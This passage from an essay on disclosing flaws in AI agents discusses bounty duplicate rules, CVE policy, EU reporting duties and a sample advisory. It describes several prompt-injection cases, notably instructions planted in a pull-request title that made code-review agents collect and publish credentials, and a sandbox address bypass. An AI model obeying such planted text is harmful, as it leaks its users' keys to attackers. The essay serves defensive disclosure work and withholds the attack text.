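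His criticism fits the history of Anthropic's workflow, where three teams kept finding new ways to reach the same kind of secret. Paying for each bypass also gives researchers a reason to hold findings back. Someone who knows three routes past a check may earn more by reporting one, waiting for the patch and then reporting the next.

But refusing to pay would not have fixed the design, and Anthropic might never have heard about the later routes, each of which was a working way to steal credentials. According to Meged, the attacks became harder to detect with every round. Automated retests are a poor substitute for people who have a reason to keep trying. AI developers seem to agree, since several are sponsoring a three-week public bounty, run by Gray Swan, for indirect prompt injection against agents in their production harnesses. The *Beam Model Technical Report* calls it the largest challenge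 of its kind.

If a programme paid for each new wording, however, a researcher could turn one good idea into a long list of "bypasses" with little extra work. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* identifies attack strategies that worked on 21 of the 41 harmful behaviours in its competition.

A programme can deal with Meged's objection by deciding payment separately from whether the case stays open. The shop could pay for the second route past a check and mark that route as closed, but keep a case open for the weakness behind both routes. It could also offer a larger award to a researcher who reports several routes together and shows what they have in common, so that researchers no longer earn more by holding findings back.

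### A rule for repeat reports

Programmes that sort reports by name will call every planted text a duplicate, while programmes that sort by wording will call every one new. It works better to compare repairs. The shop could use this rule:

> A report is a *duplicate* if the repair we have specified for an earlier report would also stop the new attack. We pay nothing for a duplicate unless it shows worse harm, in which case we pay the difference. A report is a *variant* if that repair would not stop the attack but the same check failed. We pay the normal reward for a variant and reopen the earlier case. A report is a *new flaw* if a different check should have stopped the attack. We pay the normal reward for a new flaw and open a new case. Until we have specified a repair, a report is a duplicate only if it uses the same tools to cause the same harm. If we have not released a repair within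 90 days of specifying it, the next report of the same weakness earns the normal reward, and a new 90 days begin. After two variants, an engineer who did not write the earlier repairs must review the design.

Another researcher hides instructions in a product description instead of a review, and the chatbot again sends an address to a stranger's seller account. The shop has already specified a check that keeps order details from sellers not involved in the order. That check would stop this attack too, so the report is a duplicate. If the shop had planned only to tell the model to distrust reviews, the report would be a variant and earn a bounty. Weak fixes cost the shop more in bounties over time, so it has a reason to choose a strong one early.

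In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that the fetch tool in Claude Code checked only the start of an address against its list of trusted websites, so it could accept an attacker's site as a trusted one. OSV's *GHSA-vhw5-3g5m-8ggf* (2026) gives this flaw a severity score of 7.1. The download-count flaw came later in the same tool. Comparing addresses correctly would not have stopped it, because the website really was on the trusted list, so the later report isn't a duplicate. It is a variant, because both flaws were in the decision to fetch a page without asking the user. A reviewer who looked at both might have asked whether any site where strangers can publish belongs on that list.

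Google put automatic folder trust and the failure to enforce command limits into one advisory, which Corgea's *Gemini CLI* lists under a single CVE. Requiring trust for a folder would not make the software enforce its command limits, and enforcing the limits would not stop a malicious settings file. Different checks were missing, so under the shop's rule these are two new flaws and earn two rewards, even though they share a CVE. Google credits two researchers from different firms in the advisory but doesn't specify who found what.

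Applying the rule takes more effort than comparing titles, because an engineer has to decide on a repair before the triager can close a report as a duplicate. The triager and the researcher may also disagree about whether two failures involve the same check, but this matters less than in most programmes because a variant and a new flaw pay the same amount.

### Patterns already under investigation

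Microsoft limits repeat payments more broadly. Under its Copilot rules, last revised in April 2026, a report typically earns no bounty if it concerns a pattern or category of flaw for which Microsoft is "actively investigating broad mitigations".

Microsoft has a good reason for this exclusion. If its engineers are replacing the part of Copilot that displays links, 50 reports of links that leak data help them little, and the time they spend on each one delays the replacement. Without the exclusion, Microsoft might also feel pressure to patch every report separately, the habit Meged criticises. Microsoft still reviews submissions case by case and may publicly acknowledge an unpaid report that leads to a fix.

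But Microsoft's rules don't list the patterns or include the dates when an investigation began or must end. A researcher can spend a week on a flaw before learning that it belongs to an excluded category. Anthropic, in a similar warning about ways around Claude Code's permission prompt, at least tells researchers which reports it will probably close as duplicates.

A strict reading of the wording could also exclude all prompt injection reports, because every large AI developer is investigating broad defences against prompt injection. Microsoft evidently doesn't read it that way, because it offers up to $8,000 for the category that includes prompt injection. But Microsoft reserves the right to decide at its sole discretion, so researchers still have to trust it to apply the exclusion narrowly.

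Users remain exposed while an investigation continues, and an unpaid category attracts fewer reports. Microsoft might then mistake the drop in reports for a sign that the product is safe. It could also lose the reports most useful for designing the new defence, which show attack routes its engineers hadn't considered.

Microsoft could keep most of the savings by publishing a short description of each excluded pattern, with a start date and an expiry date. If a description would help attackers too much, Microsoft could record the pattern privately and show the dated entry to any researcher whose report it rejects. It should still reward reports that demonstrate worse harm than it already knew about. Once the broad mitigation is live, Microsoft should invite researchers to attack it and pay for every route that still works.

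## Disclosing the flaw to users and the public

After a company fixes a flaw, customers may still have to install a new version, change a setting or replace a key that an attacker could have read. They won't do any of this unless they hear about the flaw. In April 2026 a researcher revealed that Anthropic, Google and GitHub had each paid for a report of a hijacked agent without publishing an advisory.

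### Three awards and no advisory

Aonan Guan, a security engineer, reported a flaw in Claude Code Security Review to Anthropic in October 2025. The agent runs on GitHub and checks proposed code changes for security problems, so it reads text written by strangers. Guan showed that an instruction planted in the title of a proposed change could make the agent gather keys and passwords from the machine it ran on and publish them in a comment. He then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to get similar results from Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. He published all three attacks on 15 April 2026.

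| | Anthropic | Google | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| First response | Asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub tokens | Accepted the report | Closed it as a known issue |
| Award | $100, November 2025 | $1,337 | $500, March 2026 |
| Repair | Blocked one command and updated the documentation | Added warnings to the model's instructions | Still looking for ways to restrict access |
| CVE or advisory by mid-April 2026 | None | None | None |

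The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes Google's award as undisclosed. The $1,337 figure comes from SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* and from Guan's own account, republished in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli* (2026).

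Anthropic's response is the hardest to understand. It rated the flaw critical and raised its severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 after finding that the attack could also steal GitHub tokens. It then paid $100, the amount its later policy offers for reports that lead it to document a risk. Anthropic told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". That is fair warning for someone about to install the tool, but a team that had installed it months earlier had no reason to reread the documentation.

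GitHub at first said it couldn't reproduce the attack and that the issue posed no significant security risk. Guan replied by pointing to a filter in Copilot's code, built to keep credentials away from the commands the agent runs, which showed that the developers had meant to prevent this kind of theft. GitHub reopened the report and paid, but called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation".

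Many projects were probably never exposed to the attack on Anthropic's tool. By default, GitHub withholds a project's secrets from changes that outsiders propose from their own copies of the code, so an outsider could steal them only if the maintainers had loosened that setting. An advisory could have told maintainers to check the setting and warned them that the repairs were partial. SecurityWeek reports that Google left the agent's tools unchanged, and that Guan expects a modified attack to work against Anthropic's tool, although he did not fully test this.

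Guan raised a similar complaint in May 2026 about Claude Code's network sandbox, which should block connections to any site the user hasn't approved. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* covers two flaws in it. Because of one, a setting meant to block all outgoing traffic allowed all of it from 20 October to 26 November 2025. That flaw received a CVE, but the CVE names the library "sandbox-runtime" instead of Claude Code, and Guan points out that most Claude Code users have never heard of that library.

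The other flaw let an attacker disguise a forbidden address as an approved one. It received no CVE, and Guan found no mention of it in the release notes. Anthropic replied that its own team had already fixed the flaw in a public code change on 27 March and released the fix on 31 March, three days before Guan's report. This explains why Anthropic treated the report as a duplicate, but not why it didn't tell users. Attackers could have found the flaw by reading the code change, even though users who read only the release notes would not have known about it.

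Anthropic is now better equipped to disclose flaws in its own products. Callahan reports in *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* that on 28 July 2026 the company became a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), which may assign CVE IDs. It has also hired a head of vulnerability disclosure.

### When a flaw gets a CVE

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) took effect in their current form on 25 August. A CNA should assign a CVE ID if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, the flaw is or will become public, and the product falls within its remit. The CNA should also disclose the flaw publicly if the flaw could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the vendor has to act or assess the risk. Guan's findings seem to meet both conditions. But "should" marks a recommendation in these rules, so a vendor can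 choose not to disclose a flaw without breaking a binding rule.

A CNA must not base its decision solely on the type of technology, such as AI or cloud computing. CVE Board members discussed this rule in We Speak CVE's *Expected Impact of the CNA Rules 4.0*, a podcast about the 2024 version of the rules, so it already applied when Guan sent his first report. CNAs should also assign an ID whether or not a fix exists. If every affected product runs only on the vendor's servers, the CVE record must carry the tag "exclusively-hosted-service", which helps security teams distinguish these products from software they have to update.

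Under the rule most relevant to prompt injection, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability. If an attacker rewords a planted review to get past the online shop's filter, the new wording should not get a CVE. But if the harness lets order details go to any seller, that is a vulnerability, whatever text exposed it. The rule makes an exception for a specific flaw in how a vendor built a defence, and this exception arguably covers Copilot's credential filter.

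The vendor normally gets the first chance to assign a CVE ID, but it can't block one for a public flaw by refusing or ignoring the request. If the vendor refuses, or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body in the CVE Program must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If one does, that body must direct another CNA to assign the ID. A researcher who hasn't published the flaw is in a weaker position, because a vendor that denies the vulnerability can force them into a formal dispute.

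The August revision also helps bounty hunters, who often have to promise confidentiality to get paid. A CNA must now offer a way to request a CVE ID without terms that restrict publication of the CVE record. If it accepts requests only through a bounty programme with such terms, it loses the first right to assign the ID.

### What the identifier achieved

Microsoft gave EchoLeak, the 2025 flaw in its business assistant, the identifier CVE-2025-32711, although it repaired the assistant on its own servers and customers had nothing to install. The repair had already stopped any attacks, but the identifier gave Aim, Microsoft, the press and customers one name for the flaw and a public record that others could check. The NVD's lower severity score came from such a check. A company deciding whether its assistant should read mail from strangers could also point to a documented case, with a vendor's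 rating, instead of a general warning about AI.

AWS similarly assigned CVE-2026-18830 to a flaw in its hosted agent service that customers didn't have to fix. Under the narrower policy that OpenAI (2025) published on 20 November, the company generally assigns IDs for software it distributes but not for server-side issues, and excludes jailbreaks and other model behaviour. Hosted OpenAI products had received CVEs before then. CVELogic's *openai CVE Vulnerabilities & CVE List* includes one for ChatGPT and one for Operator, a web agent that a malicious page could use to show the user a fake browser window and capture a password.

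A flaw in OpenAI's Atlas browser fits the policy well. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-11326 Detail*, older versions gave any page on an openai.com address access to powerful browser functions. An attacker who exploited a separate flaw in OpenAI's forum could use these functions to read a person's browsing history. OpenAI narrowed the access in a new version, which users had to install. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-11326* (2026) shows the record OpenAI published in June, which gives the first safe version, the type of weakness, the instruction to upgrade and the finders' names.

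GitHub's products have received CVEs for prompt injection too. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* describes CVE-2025-53773, a flaw that let an attacker use planted text to make GitHub Copilot edit a configuration file and then run the attacker's code. The position Guan encountered therefore can't be based on a general rule that prompt injection never qualifies for a CVE.

A CVE ID is useful only if its record is accurate. Vercel's two harness packages each received a CVE after the CoreBreak research, but The Hacker News found mistakes in both records. One names the wrong package in its description, and the other lists a fixed version that conflicts with its own text. A scanner that relies on such data could report a vulnerable system as safe.

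### Who has to act

The best argument against assigning a CVE is that users don't need to do anything about the flaw. VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, so another record that requires no action makes the useful ones harder to find. This argument is strong for a minor flaw on a vendor's own servers, but it is weaker if customers need to find out whether their data leaked, and it doesn't apply to software that customers install.

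Sometimes the vendor also has no fixed version to name. Google responded to Guan's report by giving the model extra instructions, so a record stating "fixed in version 2" would have overstated the fix. Bargury's complaint about false comfort applies here. The vendor can still publish a CVE record that lists the affected versions, describes the new instructions as a partial defence, and tells users to remove secrets they don't need.

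Vendors may also object that a hijacking is model behaviour, not a fault in code. The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability includes "a set of conditions or behaviors" that lets someone violate a security policy. A hijacked AI code reviewer that publishes its owner's keys meets that definition.

The case for a CVE is strongest where customers keep using an old version. Many teams "pin" a tool to one version so that an update can't break their work unexpectedly. Improvements to the latest release don't protect them. Scanners can flag the old version if the CVE record names it correctly, but they can't pick up a warning that appears only in the documentation. A CVE ID also gives the person responsible a reason to interrupt other work, and The Next Web notes that a security team has nothing to track without one.

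Asking who has to act resolves most cases. The table applies that test, with the CVE rules as the minimum.

| Who has to act | Example | CVE? | What to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users must install an update | The Atlas flaw | Yes | An advisory with affected and fixed versions |
| Users must change a setting or replace a key | Guan's attack on Anthropic's code reviewer | Yes, even if the software has no complete fix | An advisory with the steps, and a direct message where possible |
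| Developers must add a check to their own application | The Strands shortcut that runs a tool call without the model | Yes, if the default behaviour would surprise a careful developer | An advisory, prominent documentation and a safer default |
| Customers must find out whether data leaked | A hosted mail assistant that forwarded private messages | Yes, with the hosted-service tag | An advisory with dates, and a message to each affected customer |
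| Only the vendor must act, and the flaw was serious | EchoLeak | Yes, with the hosted-service tag | A short advisory |
| Only the vendor must act, and the flaw was minor | A link that could leak the title of one chat | Optional | A line in the release notes |
| No one can remove the weakness | The model sometimes follows planted text | No separate CVE for each wording | A plain statement of the limits |

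Strands is the hardest case in the table to judge. Under the CVE rules, a CNA should treat surprising or poorly documented defaults as vulnerabilities, but may decide otherwise if a default is well documented and widely known. AWS has documented the shortcut and has not published a separate CVE for Strands. But few developers can have known about the shortcut in August, when the researchers presented it, so assigning a CVE ID would have been the better choice then.

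### Google's automatic publication

Most bounty reports never become public. Google has started to change this for its larger awards. It will publish a report automatically if all of these conditions hold:

- The researcher submitted it on or after 1 December 2026.
- The Google & Alphabet VRP, its main bounty programme, paid at least $10,000 for it.
- At least 30 days have passed since the fix, and at least 7 since Google issued the reward and notified the researcher.
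- It did not come from a special event or a grant, which may involve unreleased products.

If Google fixes a flaw on 15 January and pays the researcher on 1 February, the report can appear on 14 February. Google expects the first reports to appear in early 2027. Researchers may stay anonymous and propose edits, and Google will also edit the reports to protect privacy.

Google's announcement doesn't mention its separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program so, read strictly, it excludes most reports of hijacked agents. If Google does include them, the reward threshold would still keep some private. The theft of sensitive data from a top-tier product would earn enough to qualify, but lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment normally would not. Guan's $1,337 report would also stay private, even though it concerned a tool that outside teams had to configure themselves.

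The size of an award is a poor guide to who needs the information. Google chose its threshold to teach researchers, and it works well for that because large awards usually go to instructive findings. Disclosure to users needs a different test, such as whether they need to take any action. The condition about the fix is also a problem for agent hijacking, because the 30 days may never begin if Google regards a hijacking as reduced but not fixed.

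Google hopes that both people and AI agents will learn from the published reports. But the planted text in a report of a hijacking could also hijack an agent that reads it, so Google should remove that text or replace it with a description before publication.

### A deadline when the fix is a new model

Outside bounty programmes, researchers often give the vendor a deadline and publish when it expires. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used products, has done this for years. Until November 2026, it gave vendors 90 days to produce a fix, then users another 30 to install it. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) replaced that rule because language models help attackers find the same flaws and can turn a patch into a working attack almost immediately. The team now publishes after 90 days whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw, according to Help Net Security's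 *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026).

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) followed three days later and set shorter deadlines for flaws that Claude finds in other people's software. The details are in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
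|---|---|---|
| Deadline in December 2026 | 90 days | 90 days |
| Deadline in 2027 | 60 days from 2 February | From 1 January, 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others |
| Deadline in 2028 | 30 days from 3 January | No further change announced |
| Delay after a patch | None | Usually 30 days before full technical details |
| Extra time | Rarely, for hardware | 14 days if the maintainer is making progress, and more for unusually complex repairs |

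Suppose a researcher reports the mailbox theft on 1 March with a 90-day deadline, which expires on 30 May. The vendor wants to train its next model, due in August, to resist planted text. In May it releases an update that cuts the attack's success rate from 60% to 5%. If the deadline depended on a fix, the researcher and the vendor could argue for weeks about whether the update counted as one. Silvanovich lists this question among the negotiations that her team can no longer manage.

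A fixed disclosure date avoids the argument and encourages the vendor to start with the right repair, a control outside the model. One example is a rule that the assistant can't write to a new address after it has read mail from a stranger. Such a control can be ready in weeks, while retraining is unlikely to end the problem by a particular day. Project Zero also wants vendors to plan for measures other than patches when a serious flaw is about to become public. The vendor can add the control by 30 May, explain its limits in an advisory, and continue retraining the model.

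The researcher should then publish how the theft worked, which product it affected and what the vendor changed, but leave out the planted email. The researcher can send its exact text privately to engineers at other vendors who need it for their tests. If the vendor has done nothing by 30 May, publication is harder to justify to users, because disconnecting the assistant from their mail may be their only protection. But they can't choose to do that unless someone tells them about the flaw.

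Willis (2025) proposed a middle option between silence and full details: about a week after reporting a flaw, Project Zero would name the vendor and product and give the report date and the deadline. For an agent, this would warn customers early without revealing which tool or source of text was involved. It might also attract attackers, who can try planted text against a named assistant more easily than they can search a large program for an unknown fault. The notice is safer once the vendor has restricted the agent's riskiest tool.

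Vendors told Project Zero that harsh deadlines could make them prioritise its reports over worse flaws reported by others. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicts that software maintainers will "burn out and give up". These objections are serious for volunteers with many reports to answer, but less so for a large company whose agent runs on its own servers, since the company can switch off a tool for every customer in an afternoon.

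According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, Anthropic's new deadlines do not generally cover reports that outsiders make to Anthropic, which fall under a separate policy. Anthropic argues that flaws no longer stay secret for 90 days because another model will probably find them. The same reasoning applies to flaws in Claude Code, so Anthropic should publish a comparable timetable for itself.

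### One technique, several vendors

Deadlines become harder to manage if the same attack works on several products. Suppose a researcher tells one vendor on 1 March and another on 1 April, and gives each 90 days. If the researcher publishes on 30 May, when the first deadline expires, attackers would learn how to target the second vendor's users a month before that vendor's deadline. The researcher should first test the other products likely to be affected, then report to all the affected vendors on the same day and set one date for publication. If the vendors are told on different days, publication has to wait for the last vendor's deadline.

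Guan found the technique in one product and later tried it on the others, so he reported it to the three companies at different times. He waited until all three had paid him before publishing, about six months after his first report. Waiting protected GitHub's customers from early publication, but it left users of Anthropic's tool without an advisory for five months after Anthropic paid him.

The CoreBreak researchers managed the timing better, as AWS, Google and Vercel had all released their main fixes before the public talk. The Hacker News reports that the researchers sent working attack code to the vendors and have not published it. Each company had to write its own advisory because the three attacks had such different prerequisites.

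Separate advisories usually mean separate CVEs. Under the CVE rules, products that share vulnerable code share one ID, while products that make the same mistake in different code should get different ones. A weakness in a model that thousands of companies use is a harder case. One ID covers all the applications if developers have no secure way to use the model. Otherwise, every application that uses it insecurely gets its own ID.

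The dispute between Thacker and Miessler affects how IDs are assigned under this rule. Thacker would say that a secure way exists, because a developer can withhold the tools that make a hijacking harmful. The shop could remove the tool for messaging sellers, so a flaw in its chatbot would get its own ID. One ID for the model might be better for Thacker's exception, an AI analyst that has to read an attacker's logs.

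By April, the CVE rules had covered AI for two years, so The Next Web's claim that there is no established framework for disclosing flaws in AI agents was already too strong for CVEs. The claim is more accurate for coordination, because researchers still have to find and contact each vendor themselves. Anthropic promises to notify every affected party before it publishes a pattern that runs through many projects, and to bring in an outside coordinator if a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days. It also allows more time for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. A flaw in the Model Context Protocol would be an example, because a change to the protocol protects nobody until harnesses and servers adopt it.

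In its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, the CVE Program is running a six-month trial of a special role for AI companies that find many flaws in other people's products. These companies must have a person check each finding, look for duplicates and warn the supplier before publication. If the supplier is not a CNA, the AI company may assign a CVE ID after 72 hours unless another CNA already has. The pilot should reduce duplicate records, but it doesn't give an independent researcher a single place to report one technique to five vendors. A shared coordinator could provide one if it also protected the unpublished attack text.

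### Reporting duties in the EU

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes some disclosure compulsory for products with digital elements sold in the EU, including software that customers install, such as a browser or a coding agent. From 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a remedy becoming available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and tell them how to protect themselves.

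A bounty report doesn't normally trigger this reporting duty, which depends on reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw. But a triager who searches the logs to confirm a report may find that an attacker has already used it. The company then has 24 hours to report it, so the triager needs to know whom to contact, even at night. A service that runs only on a website, like the shop's chatbot, will usually fall outside the Act. If customers' addresses leaked, EU data protection law sets a separate 72-hour deadline.

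Manufacturers are supposed to report through a single platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to cyberresilienceact.eu (2026), an independent guide, the platform was not yet working on 10 August, and ENISA planned to open it by 11 September. At first, companies would have to file reports manually because the platform would not accept automatic submissions from their software.

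The Act's remaining duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to publish information about the vulnerabilities they fix, including how severe they are and what users should do. A vendor that fixes a serious flaw in an installed agent and mentions it only in a code change will find it hard to show that it has complied.

### A model advisory

The example below is for an imaginary code-review agent with a flaw like the one Guan found. The CVE Program reserves numbers beginning with CVE-1900 for examples.

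> **Planted text can make Kestrel Review publish a project's keys**
>
> 1. *Who is affected.* You are affected if you use versions 2.0 to 2.6 and let proposals from outsiders start the agent with access to your keys. Projects that kept our default settings are not affected.
> 2. *What you should do.* Install version 2.7. Then replace every key that the agent could read, because an update does not cancel a stolen key. Check the agent's comments and logs since 3 March for keys it may have published.
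> 3. *If you cannot update.* Stop the agent from running on proposals from outsiders, or remove its keys.
> 4. *What an attacker could do.* Anyone able to propose a change could hide instructions in it and make the agent publish your keys, without anyone on your team clicking or approving anything.
> 5. *What we changed.* The agent can no longer reach the keys. Planted text can still mislead it, so do not rely on its review alone.
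> 6. *Known attacks.* We searched the logs of our hosted service from 3 March to 20 April and found no attacks. We cannot see the logs of customers who run the agent themselves.
> 7. *Severity.* The flaw is listed as CVE-1900-0001 and has a CVSS 3.1 score of 7.5 (high). The attack worked in 14 of 20 test runs on version 2.6.
> 8. *Dates and credit.* A. Researcher reported the flaw on 2 April. We released the fix on 20 April and published this notice on 21 April. We will update it if anyone finds a way around the fix.

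The title names the product and the harm because a busy maintainer couldn't tell from "prompt injection in Kestrel Review" whether to stop work. The settings come first so that most readers can see whether they need to read on. The pilot rules for AI companies similarly recommend recording the conditions an attack needs and suggesting protections for people who can't update immediately.

Vendors should tell users to replace their keys as prominently as they tell them to install the update. In Guan's attack on Anthropic's tool, the stolen credentials could also appear in a log that maintainers rarely read, so a team might install the fix and leave a working key in public view. Vendors should also be honest about the limits of their search for past attacks. The Hacker News noted that none of the advisories or CVE records for the CoreBreak flaws addressed whether anyone had used them against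 a live system. Saying that this was unknown would have been more useful to customers than leaving it out.

The advisory describes how the attack works but leaves out the text planted to hijack the agent. Customers don't need that text to protect themselves, and some will ask their own agents to summarise the advisory, which could hijack those agents too if the text were included.

A vendor whose agent runs only on its own servers can use the same form with dates in place of version numbers. The vendor should tell customers when the flaw began, when the repair reached everyone, and how to find out whether their account was affected. If an attacker could have written to the agent's memory, customers also need a way to inspect and clear it, because a planted instruction can still affect the agent's behaviour after the repair.
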